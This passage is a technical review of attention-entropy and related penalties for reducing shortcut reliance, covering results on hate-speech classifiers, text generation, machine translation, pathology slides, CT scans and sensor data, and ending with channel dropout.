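Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two sets of posts labelled for misogyny, one English and one Italian, and on a set of English posts that target many groups. Each set has between 4,000 and 5,100 training posts. About half of the posts in the misogyny sets are hateful, compared with 88% in the multi-target set.

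The bias test fills the blank in template sentences such as "I hate all ___" and "I love all ___" with each identity term in turn. The English misogyny test has 12 terms for women in 1,464 sentences, the Italian one has 18 in 1,908, and the multi-target one has 50 terms in 77,000. Every term appears equally often in hateful and harmless sentences, so the identity term (the shortcut) carries no information about the label, while the core feature still predicts it. None of the experiments on attention weights created this condition.

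AUC is the probability that a model gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. Subgroup AUC compares sentences that share an identity term. Cross-term AUC compares harmless sentences containing one term with hateful sentences containing the others. F1 also depends on the score threshold for classifying a sentence as hateful. Weighted F1 averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size.

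The table includes a method that Kennedy and colleagues published in 2020. It estimates how much each word on a fixed list affects the prediction and penalises that effect during training. All values are percentages, and the last column shows results on ordinary held-out posts.

| Data and method | Subgroup AUC | Cross-term AUC | Templates: weighted F1 | Templates: F1, hateful class | Held-out posts: weighted F1 |
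|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English misogyny, BERT | 70.97 | 66.62 | 58.19 | 64.61 | 69.60 |
| English misogyny, word list | 78.11 | 76.60 | 51.88 | 58.89 | 57.39 |
| English misogyny, list with words missing | 68.58 | 67.38 | 38.49 | 41.38 | 51.14 |
| English misogyny, EAR | 80.08 | 75.18 | 62.59 | 70.58 | 70.90 |
| Italian misogyny, BERT | 47.30 | 47.54 | 39.72 | 61.17 | 81.57 |
| Italian misogyny, translated list | 45.54 | 45.88 | 46.34 | 51.62 | 80.28 |
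| Italian misogyny, EAR | 48.59 | 48.65 | 40.64 | 62.71 | 83.29 |
| Multi-target, BERT | 69.38 | 67.12 | 50.24 | 39.65 | 64.70 |
| Multi-target, word list | 56.15 | 55.58 | 33.79 | 59.89 | 76.49 |
| Multi-target, EAR | 74.31 | 71.25 | 40.09 | 67.45 | 83.05 |

On the English misogyny data, EAR improved on plain BERT in every column, and subgroup AUC rose for each of the 12 terms. The two F1 scores imply only rough error rates, because the published figures average ten runs. A single classifier with these scores would catch about 86% of the hateful templates with EAR and 75% without it, and would wrongly flag about 57% of the harmless ones with EAR and 56% without it. At the default threshold, the penalty therefore seems to have left false alarms, the original problem, unchanged. Because EAR ranks the templates better, a higher threshold could reduce false alarms.

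The Italian templates provide almost no evidence about the penalty. The score rises from 47.30 to 48.59, but both values are slightly below the 50 expected from random ranking, even though both models do well on ordinary Italian posts.

On the multi-target data, subgroup AUC rose by five points, but weighted F1 on the templates fell from 50.24 to 40.09. A classifier that labeled every template hateful would score 33.3 on weighted F1 and 66.7 on F1 for the hateful class, and EAR's scores are close to both. By the same approximate calculation, the share of harmless templates flagged as hateful rose from about 26% to about 93%.

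This can happen because AUC doesn't measure a bias that all the identity terms share. Suppose a model adds the same amount to the score of any sentence that names a group. Every template names one, so the ranking of the templates stays the same and neither AUC changes, but harmless sentences cross the threshold for hateful. For example, another baseline, which gives training examples different weights, reached a subgroup AUC of 74.14 on the multi-target data, almost equal to EAR's, but its F1 scores match those of a classifier that labels everything hateful.

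Differences in training make it hard to attribute even the English gains to the penalty. Attanasio and colleagues trained EAR for 20 epochs (passes through the data), a number chosen by search, without early stopping. They trained plain BERT for up to 30 epochs but stopped when the validation loss had not improved for five. They do not report results for plain BERT after 20 epochs. On the multi-target data, weighted F1 on ordinary posts rose by 18 points, a large effect for a penalty that the second softmax makes so weak. The longer training may account for some of this gain.

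They also used attention entropy to find suspicious words in ordinary BERT models, by listing the words with the lowest average entropy at their positions. The lists contained slurs and insults, but also "girls" in the English misogyny data and "bella" (beautiful) in the Italian. Several of the listed words occurred almost only in hateful posts. The lists can help check a data set, but they do not measure reliance. Low entropy at a word's position means the word's new vector draws on few other words, but the classifier may still ignore that vector.

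### Penalising a list of identity words

A developer who already knows which words cause problems can penalise their importance directly. Kennedy and colleagues used a list of about two dozen terms, mostly for religious, racial and sexual groups. Only two of them, "woman" and "women", are among the 12 terms in the English misogyny templates. The method still raised subgroup AUC from 70.97 to 78.11 and had a slightly higher cross-term AUC than EAR.

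Attanasio and colleagues then removed those two words from the list to imitate a developer who had overlooked a group. Subgroup AUC fell to 68.58, below that of plain BERT. For Italian, they machine-translated the list, and AUC was again lower than with plain BERT, though all the models were below chance. In both cases EAR, which doesn't need a list, had a higher AUC than the list-based method.

This is the best argument for a dispersion penalty over a list, because a list can't include shortcuts that nobody has noticed. But the comparison between the two methods is less decisive than it looks from the averages, because the two-point gap in subgroup AUC is small beside the variation in the list method's results between random starts. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 37% for the list method and 13% for EAR. The list method was also much less accurate than plain BERT on ordinary English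 posts, so it may have been poorly tuned for this data set. EAR took less computing time than the list method, with 22 hours for ten runs compared with 72. Plain BERT took 7.

### Rescaling attention after training

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, whose final version appeared in 2024, questioned whether more entropy makes a classifier fairer at all. They left the training loss alone and changed the attention of finished models. Their method, entropy-based attention temperature scaling (EAT), multiplies every attention score by a number β before the softmax:

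a = softmax(βz)

β is the reciprocal of the softmax temperature, and every attention layer in the model uses the same value. A β below 1 spreads the attention weights, and a β above 1 concentrates them.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa on three English data sets: about 16,000 Twitter posts labelled for sexism, 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and 1.8 million comments from the Jigsaw toxicity data. Their main fairness measure, demographic parity, uses template sentences in which they swap the gender words:

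DP = 1 − |share flagged with the original words − share flagged after the swap|

For each model they tried values of β from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the highest parity on validation data, provided that AUC fell by less than 3%. They also trained EAR models for comparison, searching a wider range of penalty strengths than Attanasio and colleagues had. The table shows the chosen β and the percentage change in parity, with one standard deviation over five runs. The last column shows results for adding copies of the training texts with the gender words swapped.

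| Data | Model | Best β | Fairer direction | Change with EAT | Change with EAR | Change with swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BERT | 0.5 | more entropy | +1.87 ± 0.86 | −3.30 ± 2.68 | +1.83 ± 0.93 |
| Twitter | RoBERTa | 4 | less entropy | +0.94 ± 0.68 | −0.19 ± 1.03 | +1.96 ± 1.37 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.3 | more entropy | +2.72 ± 0.73 | −1.46 ± 1.04 | +0.79 ± 1.18 |
| Wikipedia | RoBERTa | 9 | less entropy | +2.32 ± 0.77 | +0.27 ± 0.37 | +1.12 ± 0.94 |
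| Jigsaw | BERT | 0.4 | more entropy | +2.28 ± 0.17 | −0.08 ± 0.49 | +2.22 ± 0.48 |
| Jigsaw | RoBERTa | 0.5 | more entropy | +0.60 ± 0.64 | −0.41 ± 0.93 | +1.24 ± 0.73 |

For BERT, the fairest setting always increased attention entropy, but for RoBERTa the direction depended on the data. This pattern mostly persisted when Zayed and colleagues combined EAT with five other methods for reducing bias. Including the cases without another method, the best β was below 1 (more entropy) in all 18 combinations with BERT and above 1 (less entropy) in 11 of 18 with RoBERTa. One of those 11 was a model already trained with EAR on the Wikipedia comments. Its best β was 10, so the fairest setting reduced the entropy that EAR was meant to increase.

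Zayed and colleagues attribute the difference to where the stereotyped words are. Widening the context a model attends to dilutes these words if the narrow context already contained them, and introduces them if it didn't. This explanation fits the table, but they did not test it by locating the words. Attention sinks could also contribute, since a β below 1 moves weight from the sinks to all the other tokens, including identity words.

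Unlike EAR, EAT is applied to a finished model, as in the earlier experiments. The value vectors and the classifier have no chance to adapt, so its results cannot show what a penalty would do during training. RoBERTa does better on Twitter data with a higher β, but this does not prove that training with a dispersion penalty would harm it.

The EAR column tests the penalty directly, however, and parity never clearly improved. The losses for BERT are harder to interpret. The weakest penalty strength in the search, 0.000001, would hardly differ from no penalty, so a careful choice of strength should have avoided a large loss. Either the strength chosen on validation data did not carry over to the test data, or results varied greatly between training runs.

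A classifier that flags everything or nothing gets a perfect demographic parity score of 1, so parity can improve because a model flags fewer template sentences of any kind. The limit on AUC does not prevent this, because AUC does not depend on the classification threshold. Zayed and colleagues also measured parity separately for toxic and harmless sentences, and on the Jigsaw data it did not improve for the harmless ones. They acknowledge that the templates are simple and leave out non-binary gender identities.

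### A retest that swaps the group

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) appear to have done the most recent retest of EAR, in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. Their retest includes the measure closest to reliance. They took comments that mention a group, replaced the identity words with those of another group, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They did this for race, gender and religion, and excluded slurs because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

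They also measured gaps between groups in accuracy, false positives and false negatives. The table gives the swap results and the false-negative gap, in percentage points, for BERT on the Civil Comments data. Lower is better for both.

| Identity | Swap effect: BERT | Swap effect: EAR | Swap effect: swapped copies | False-negative gap: BERT | False-negative gap: EAR | False-negative gap: swapped copies |
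|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3.17 | 2.95 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 11.71 | 18.45 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 11.98 | 7.11 | 7.57 |
| Religion | 1.27 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 30.90 | 26.52 | 24.12 |

EAR hardly changed the effect of swapping identity words. The effect fell slightly for race, stayed the same for gender and rose for religion. Training on copies with swapped identities reduced it in all three cases, by a factor of six for race. If a dispersion penalty made BERT rely less on identity words, this test should have shown it.

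The gaps between groups changed more, but not consistently. With EAR, all three gaps narrowed for religion but widened for race. Across the four measures and three kinds of identity, EAR improved six results and worsened six. The swapped copies also widened some gaps, so reducing reliance on an identity word does not by itself equalise error rates. Comments about different groups can differ in topic and wording, which may lead the classifier to make more mistakes on some of them.

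One reason EAR may miss a shortcut is that it averages the attention heads before it measures entropy. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews and traced their effect inside language models. They found attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the names' effect.

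Averaging attention over heads can hide a head that attends to a single token. Suppose that one of BERT's 12 heads in a layer puts all its weight on a name, while the other 11 spread theirs evenly over 32 tokens. The name then has an average weight of 0.11, and each of the other tokens has 0.029. The entropy of this average is 3.40 nats, or 98% of the maximum, and the second softmax then flattens the average further.

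Most of this evidence is about old models, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Wang and colleagues used prompts, not EAR, to try to make the larger language models in their study fairer. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether an entropy penalty reduces a large language model's reliance on identity words.

### Attention entropy in text generation

Research on text generation also has mixed results, and it mostly measures text quality instead of reliance. In 2023, Bonaldi and colleagues studied replies to hate speech, which models often write so vaguely that they would fit almost any hateful post. Among 200 replies rated by people for specificity, those with higher attention entropy tended to be more specific (rank correlation 0.42). Length may explain part of this. Later tokens can have higher entropy, so longer replies tend to have a higher average, and they also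 have more room for specific arguments.

They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, with EAR and with KLAR, their variant that directs attention towards listed words. One test used hateful posts about groups that also appeared in training. The other left one group out of training at a time, to test whether the model had learned more than the vocabulary for particular groups. They generated replies using two methods of choosing words, contrastive search and beam search. Annotators rated the replies' specificity from 1 to 5, and the repetition rate measured how often the replies reused phrases.

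| Test and search method | Specificity: no penalty | Specificity: KLAR | Specificity: EAR | Repetition: no penalty | Repetition: KLAR | Repetition: EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar groups, contrastive | 2.62 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| Familiar groups, beam | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.62 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Unseen group, contrastive | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Unseen group, beam | 2.10 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |

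With an unseen group, both penalties raised specificity, and EAR raised it most. With familiar groups, EAR lowered specificity under contrastive search and barely changed it under beam search. This pattern would be expected if the penalty reduced dependence on familiar vocabulary, but the gains are at most 0.19 on a five-point scale, and repetition increased in every case. The study did not remove or swap any words, so it cannot show whether reliance on them changed.

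Zayed and colleagues tried EAT on GPT-Neo, a family of language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Setting β to 0.9, which slightly raises attention entropy, made the models' responses less toxic on prompts about professions, religions and other groups, and did little harm to language modelling performance. On seven general benchmarks, lowering entropy improved five of the smallest model's scores, while raising it improved two.

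In machine translation, Araabi and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and tried to make attention more concentrated. They trained English-to-German systems on different amounts of data and measured attention entropy in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Average entropy was 66% of the maximum with 100,000 sentence pairs and 42% with four million. For the smaller set, their method, EaDRA, reduced average entropy to 18%. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations, rose from 13.5 to 16.2.

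EaDRA has three possible terms. One penalises entropy in each word's attention, and another penalises neighbouring words for attending to distant positions. The third rewards high entropy in the attention averaged over all the words of a sentence, so that they do not all attend to the same token. In preliminary experiments, the distance term made the word-level entropy term redundant, and the tuned settings include strengths only for the other two. With the distance term alone, attention collapsed onto a single token and BLEU fell to 0.7. The sentence-level term alone gave a BLEU of 15.2 and achieved more than half of the full gain.

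In translation, each word's attention became concentrated, but a term that spreads attention across the sentence was essential, so the result is not simple evidence against dispersion. The benefit also shrank with more data, and with a million sentence pairs the best version raised BLEU only from 24.1 to 24.7. Araabi and colleagues suggest that focused attention might make translations more stable when someone alters the source sentence, but they did not test this.

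*Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs* (2025) penalises attention entropy in language models and, like an entropy target, allows a tolerance margin. A wider margin left more heads with high entropy. The penalty improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, by 7.8% in one simplified architecture. This improvement doesn't show whether the model relied more or less on a shortcut, because a shortcut still works on text like the training data.

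## Results on medical images and sensor data

Pathologists often give a whole microscope slide one label, such as "tumour" or "normal", without marking where the tumour is. A scanned slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, which is too large for a network to process at once. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) trains a classifier from these slide-level labels. Software cuts the tissue into thousands of patches, and a pretrained network turns each patch into a feature vector. An attention layer then combines these vectors, and a classifier predicts the slide's label.

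In the standard two-class version, a slide is positive if at least one patch is positive. The attention layer therefore has to find a few informative patches without patch labels. The basic design, attention-based MIL (ABMIL), meets two of the conditions under which dispersion limits reliance, because each value vector depends on only one patch and nothing bypasses the attention layer. But it does not cap the length of the value vectors.

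Attention in these networks is often highly concentrated. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, found that the ten patches with the largest weights received more than 85% of the attention in each of three data sets. In the CAMELYON16 data set, 129 of 155 tumour slides contained between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches, so the network gave little weight to most of the evidence. Training sets usually contain only a few hundred slides, and a network can memorise peculiarities of a few patches in each.

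### Accuracy with an entropy penalty

AEM adds negative attention entropy to ABMIL's loss. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CAMELYON16, CAMELYON17 and a private collection of cell samples called LBC. CAMELYON16 has 270 training slides and 130 test slides of lymph nodes. For CAMELYON17, they trained on slides from three hospitals and tested on 200 slides from two others. LBC has 1,989 slides in four diagnostic classes.

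The table shows F1 scores without and with the penalty, averaged over classes and five training runs. ResNet-18 learned its features from ordinary photographs and ViT-S from microscope slides. ViT-B and ViT-L learned theirs from pathology images paired with text.

| Feature extractor | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON17 | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.759 → 0.769 | 0.481 → 0.482 | 0.469 → 0.532 |
| ViT-S | 0.914 → 0.951 | 0.522 → 0.638 | 0.595 → 0.664 |
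| ViT-B | 0.944 → 0.949 | 0.557 → 0.673 | 0.569 → 0.602 |
| ViT-L | 0.953 → 0.967 | 0.610 → 0.676 | 0.621 → 0.683 |

F1 rose in all twelve cases, and AUC rose in ten. The gain depended heavily on the features. On CAMELYON17, it was 0.116 with ViT-S and ViT-B but only 0.001 with ResNet-18. The ViT-S gain on CAMELYON16 is also smaller than it may appear, because a change of 0.037 in accuracy would amount to about five of the 130 slides. With ViT-S features on CAMELYON17, the penalty also reduced the standard deviation of F1 across runs from 0.050 to 0.007.

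The benefit seems to come from less overfitting. On LBC, ABMIL's test loss began to rise after about 20 passes through the data, while the loss with AEM stayed lower and more stable. Zhang and colleagues also observed that slides with higher attention entropy were more often classified correctly. This is weak evidence that entropy itself helps, because a large lesion lets attention spread over more of the slide and also makes the slide easier to classify.

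The best penalty strength varied by a factor of 40, from λ = 0.005 on CAMELYON16 to 0.1 on LBC and 0.2 on CAMELYON17, where 0.2 was the largest value tried. Spreading attention from one patch to 100 lowers the loss by 0.02 at the smallest strength and by 0.92 at the largest. Developers have to choose λ from very little data. The validation sets for the two CAMELYON collections contained about 30 slides each, all from the same sources as the training slides.

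The penalty was less reliable with other attention mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues added it to ordinary multi-head attention and to DSMIL, which weights each patch by its similarity to the highest-scoring one. Performance improved in 9 of 12 comparisons. The changes for multi-head attention were small, and DSMIL did slightly better without the penalty on CAMELYON16 with ViT-S features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these mechanisms already produce more varied attention. The KL variant discussed earlier outperformed ABMIL only on LBC.

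### What equal weights cost

Zhang and colleagues also tested mean pooling, the plain average that AEM approaches at very large λ. Harvey and colleagues tested it on CT scans, where each input channel is a two-dimensional slice of the scan. The table gives AUC for classifying the whole slide or scan. The microscope results use ViT-S features.

| Data | Input channel | Equal weights | Learned attention |
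|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | patch | 0.569 | 0.945 |
| CAMELYON17 | patch | 0.751 | 0.853 |
| LBC | patch | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Head CT | slice | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| Chest CT | slice | 0.669 | 0.664 |
| Abdomen CT | slice | 0.625 | 0.639 |

The classifier with equal weights does little better than chance on CAMELYON16, because a tumour may cover only a small part of the slide and equal weighting dilutes its signal.

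On the CT scans, weighting all slices equally barely reduced performance. In head scans with a haemorrhage, a continuous block of affected slices covers 35% of the scan on average, so averaging keeps much of the signal. This doesn't explain the result for chest scans, where the affected block covers only 9% on average. To estimate how much attention could help, Harvey and colleagues trained classifiers that pooled only the slices experts had marked as abnormal. These reached an AUC of 0.927 for heads, 0.700 for chests and 0.776 for abdomens. With these features, even perfect attention would therefore raise the AUC for chest scans by only about 0.03. The larger gap for abdomens may be partly an artefact, since Harvey and colleagues suspect that incomplete scans inflated the 0.776.

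On LBC, equal weights and unpenalised attention have nearly the same AUC, 0.827 and 0.831, but AEM reaches 0.874. A moderate penalty can therefore help even when complete dispersion brings no benefit.

### Masking the patches with the most attention

ACMIL tries to reduce attention concentration by masking patches, only during training. It ranks the patches by attention weight, sets the weight of each of the top ten to zero with a probability of 0.6, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

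Suppose the top ten patches each receive 8.5% of the attention and all the others together receive 15%. In a typical step, ACMIL masks six of the ten. After rescaling, the remaining four have about 17% each, and the other patches' combined share roughly doubles to 31%. Zhang and colleagues chose not to mask all ten every time because that would discard key evidence and make the training data differ too much from the test data.

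Masking has an advantage over an entropy penalty in preventing reliance on a single input feature, because it removes a patch's whole contribution. The model cannot make up for the lost weight with a longer value vector, and the task loss rises if the prediction depended on that patch. However, ACMIL chooses which patches to mask by attention weight alone, so it would not mask a patch with a small weight and a very long value vector. Masking also fails when a shortcut occurs in many patches, because the unmasked ones still contain it.

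ACMIL combines masking with the five attention branches and diversity penalty described earlier, so its scores do not isolate the effect of masking. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues using ViT-S features, AEM had a higher F1 than ACMIL on all three data sets, by 0.088 on CAMELYON17 but only about 0.01 on the other two. ACMIL had the higher AUC on CAMELYON16 (0.978 against 0.967) and LBC (0.897 against 0.874).

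Adding the entropy penalty to ACMIL raised its F1 on CAMELYON17 from 0.550 to 0.603, still below the 0.638 of AEM alone. On the other two data sets, the combination changed F1 by at most 0.002.

### Does the penalty need to know the content?

Ye and colleagues object that an entropy penalty ignores content, so it treats a tumour patch and a blank patch alike if they have the same attention weight. It also cannot represent relationships between patches. They also found that attention on the same slide kept shifting between passes through the training data. ASMIL addresses both problems with the anchor described earlier.

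The objection is accurate about the penalty's formula, but a network trained with AEM also has a task loss, which does depend on content. Ye and colleagues added the anchor to plain ABMIL as well as testing the complete ASMIL, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison between the anchor and the penalty. The table gives F1 followed by AUC, with ViT-S features. BRACS is a set of breast-tissue slides classed as benign, atypical or malignant.

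| Method | CAMELYON16 | CAMELYON17 | BRACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.914 / 0.945 | 0.522 / 0.853 | 0.680 / 0.866 |
| ACMIL | 0.954 / 0.974 | 0.562 / 0.863 | 0.722 / 0.888 |
| AEM (ABMIL with entropy penalty) | 0.947 / 0.974 | 0.647 / 0.887 | 0.742 / 0.905 |
| ABMIL with softmax anchor | 0.951 / 0.963 | 0.573 / 0.871 | 0.751 / 0.877 |
| ABMIL with sigmoid anchor | 0.953 / 0.967 | 0.574 / 0.883 | 0.753 / 0.887 |
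| Complete ASMIL | 0.965 / 0.985 | 0.689 / 0.898 | 0.781 / 0.914 |

The full ASMIL has the best scores, but it also uses a different architecture and randomly drops half of its summary tokens during training. On plain ABMIL, the anchor has no clear advantage over the entropy penalty. AEM has a higher AUC on all three data sets and a much higher F1 on CAMELYON17, while the sigmoid anchor has a slightly higher F1 on the other two. Content-dependent targets may still help, but these results do not show that an entropy penalty is inadequate without them.

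Most of the anchor's improvement in F1 also appears before the sigmoid replaces the softmax. On BRACS, for example, the anchor adds 0.071 with softmax, and switching to sigmoid adds another 0.002. This suggests that keeping attention stable matters more for F1 than dispersing it, at least in ABMIL.

Another experiment supports Ye and colleagues' warning about indiscriminate flattening. In the full ASMIL on BRACS, an anchor with an ordinary softmax gave an F1 of 0.759. Raising the softmax temperature to 2, 4 or 8 spread the anchor's attention but lowered F1 to between 0.667 and 0.712. The sigmoid anchor, which is meant to equalise only the high-scoring inputs, gave 0.781.

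The comparison is not a fully independent replication, because Ye and colleagues probably reused the AEM paper's ABMIL scores for the two CAMELYON sets. The scores match exactly, including the standard deviations. Ye and colleagues also tested features from UNI, a large pretrained pathology model. With these features, AEM raised F1 on CAMELYON17 from 0.605 to 0.633 but lowered AUC from 0.885 to 0.863, and ASMIL's AUC was also below ABMIL's. Better pretrained features therefore do not guarantee that dispersion helps on slides from new hospitals.

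### Pulling attention towards a bell curve

Harvey and colleagues designed their bell-curve penalty, Normal Guidance, to help attention locate the abnormal slices in a CT scan, assuming that these slices are usually next to each other. The penalty often concentrates attention rather than spreading it out.

The measure of localisation was the probability that an abnormal slice has a higher attention weight than a normal slice in the same scan. One baseline did not use the images and always weighted slices by a bell curve centred on the middle slice.

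| Method | Head: localisation | Chest: localisation | Abdomen: localisation | Chest: scan AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed curve on the middle slice | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 | – |
| ABMIL | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 | 0.664 |
| ABMIL with Normal Guidance | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 | 0.678 |

ABMIL's attention located abnormalities less well than a curve that did not use the scan's contents. With Normal Guidance, the chest localisation score rose by 0.308, almost to the level of a model trained on slice labels. But the AUC for classifying the whole scan rose by only 0.014, less than its standard deviation across data splits. A penalty can therefore greatly improve the attention map with little change in predictive performance.

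Normal Guidance depends on attention starting in roughly the right place. Harvey and colleagues also created artificial scans with a weak signal in a random block of 12 slices. ABMIL located the block little better than chance (0.546), and adding the bell curve did not help (0.541). Because the curve follows the current attention, it can smooth a mistaken pattern without correcting it. Harvey and colleagues did not compare Normal Guidance with AEM.

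### Better accuracy and heatmaps are not tests of reliance

Researchers often display attention weights as a heatmap over the slide. In three CAMELYON16 examples from the AEM paper, the penalty spread attention over more of the tumour, and the heatmaps matched expert outlines more closely. That may help a pathologist find the tumour, but it does not show that the prediction depends on more of the tissue.

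Attention weights are often not identifiable. Ye and colleagues found that different weights could give the same weighted sum of a slide's ViT-S feature vectors for 99.2% of slides in CAMELYON16, 99.8% in CAMELYON17 and 96.1% in BRACS. On one of these slides, a network could in principle produce a broader heatmap while passing exactly the same vector to the classifier. Harvey and colleagues caution that even when attention matches expert annotations, the attended slices may not be responsible for the prediction.

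Higher accuracy does not show that a model relies less on a shortcut if the shortcut also works in the test data. The CAMELYON17 results come closest to a useful test because the test slides come from hospitals absent from training. But Zhang and colleagues did not report scores on new slides from the training hospitals, so the penalty may have improved accuracy everywhere by reducing overfitting, without narrowing the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

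Dispersion also has no direct effect on a shortcut that is present in every patch. Different hospitals stain tissue and scan slides differently, and a network can learn to associate these differences with a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital's stain adds the same vector s to the value vector vᵢ of every patch. Since the attention weights aᵢ sum to one, the layer's output is

Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ + s) = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + s

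The full stain shift reaches the classifier whatever the attention weights are. Equal weights can make the shift easier to detect because they average out the differences between patches. A shift one tenth the standard deviation of independent patch noise is hard to see in one patch, but averaged over 10,000 equally weighted patches, it is ten times the standard deviation of the remaining noise.

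Attention can create a shortcut when it is more dispersed in one class than in the other. Harvey and colleagues encountered this problem while designing their classifiers with expert-marked slices. If they averaged all the slices of a normal scan but only the abnormal slices of a positive one, the dark slices at the ends of the scan were included only in the normal averages. A classifier could then classify scans almost perfectly by checking how dark the average was. They avoided this by giving normal scans the same pattern of slice weights as positive ones.

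An experimenter could test reliance directly by adding a small coloured mark to one patch in 95% of the tumour slides and 5% of the normal slides used for training, then training ABMIL with and without the penalty. Both models would then be tested on slides with the mark, on the same slides without it, and on slides of the other class with the mark added. If the penalty reduces reliance, the mark should change the predictions less, while accuracy on unmarked slides stays about the same. Repeating the experiment with a tint over the whole slide would show whether the penalty fails when every patch contains the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment for AEM, and neither do Ye and colleagues or Harvey and colleagues for their methods.

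An earlier method for ordinary photographs, *Attention Diversification for Domain Generalization* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2022), addressed shortcuts more directly. It builds on the observation that networks trained on different domains, such as photographs and sketches, learn different domain-specific features. One of its penalties makes the feature maps inside a convolutional network peak at different places in the image. Another uses separate models for each training domain to encourage attention to task-relevant features and suppress attention to domain-specific ones. The method is closer to ACMIL's diversity penalty than to an entropy penalty, and good performance on a new domain still does not show how much the network relies on any one part of an image.

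### Sensors, modalities and time-series variables

Few researchers seem to have tested dispersion penalties on sensor data. As of October 2026, no one appears to have trained the same sensor network with and without such a penalty and then removed or corrupted each sensor in turn. The sensor studies described earlier give only indirect evidence.

Ye and colleagues tested ASMIL on several small data sets, four of which have five to seven inputs per example on average, about as many as a typical sensor system. The inputs are either shapes of a molecule or regions of a photograph. ASMIL's accuracy was 0.01 to 0.06 higher than ABMIL's, but the standard deviations were mostly as large as the differences. Unlike sensors, these inputs have no fixed identity, and Ye and colleagues did not test what happens when one goes wrong.

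Results on slides may not carry over to sensors for two reasons. First, a tumour often covers many patches that provide similar evidence. If 100 such patches share the attention equally, changing one can move the output by at most B/50, using the earlier limit of 2aᵢB for fixed attention weights. With four equally weighted sensors, the limit is B/2, and the other three may not contain the information that the failed one supplied. Second, the network can undo the penalty more easily with sensors. If each sensor has its own encoder, the encoder for a sensor whose attention the penalty has reduced can learn to output larger values. With patches, the same network processes every patch and has to detect which patches' values to enlarge.

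Time series raise a further design problem, because attention can cover sensors, time steps or both. Suppose one softmax covers four sensors at 100 time steps, or 400 inputs. If all the attention falls on one sensor but spreads evenly over time, the entropy is log 100, which is 77% of the maximum, log 400. An ordinary entropy penalty would treat this as fairly dispersed attention. To limit dependence on one sensor, a developer should add up each sensor's weights over time and compute the entropy of the four totals, which is zero in this example.

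A useful experiment would be to train the network from the same random starts at several penalty strengths, including zero, and then test it separately with each sensor disconnected, frozen at its last reading, or given readings from an example of another class. The results should include the error for the worst sensor, since an average over sensors can hide one that the network cannot do without. The lengths of the value vectors would also show whether the network had made up for lower attention weights. If the weights become equal but the worst-sensor error stays the same, the penalty has changed the attention without reducing reliance on that sensor.

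## Dropout over input channels

Channel dropout removes whole input channels at random during training, so the network must make some predictions without each channel. Unlike a dispersion penalty, it raises the task loss when the network depends on a channel that has been removed. This prepares the network well for a missing channel, but much less well for one that is present and misleading.

### The algorithm

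1. For each training example, draw a random mask that marks each channel as kept or removed. In the simplest version, each channel is removed independently with probability p, the dropout rate.
2. Blank out every number that belongs to a removed channel, before any layer mixes the channels.
3. Multiply the remaining channels by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected input stays the same, or put a marker in the gap.
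4. Compute the task loss and update the network as usual.
5. After training, use all the channels without any rescaling.

Ordinary dropout has a different effect because it removes single numbers or hidden units rather than whole input channels. *A unified representation network for segmentation with missing modalities* (2019) makes this distinction for medical scans, where channel dropout zeroes an entire imaging modality and ordinary dropout acts on voxels. If a sensor supplies 915 numbers and ordinary dropout removes each with probability 0.2, about 730 survive in a typical step, so the network almost never has to work without the sensor.

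Attention dropout, a standard option in transformers, sets random attention weights to zero. In a single attention layer over unmixed channels, this nearly removes the affected channels, as when ACMIL masks the most-attended patches. In a deeper network, a channel's information can still pass through other heads or through the paths described earlier that bypass the attention weights, whereas blanking the channel at the input blocks all of these paths.

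### A penalty on contributions

The effect of channel dropout on a linear model can be calculated exactly. Let f = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where each input xᵢ has mean zero. Dropout multiplies each xᵢ by a random factor that is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p).

The masked prediction f̃ therefore equals f on average. Because the masks are independent, its variance for a given example is [p/(1 − p)] Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance, so over the whole data set

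E[(y − f̃)²] = E[(y − f)²] + [p/(1 − p)] Σᵢ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ)

The second term is the ridge regression penalty on squared coefficients, applied after scaling every input to the same variance. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) describe this equivalence between dropout and the penalty in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* and extend it to other models.

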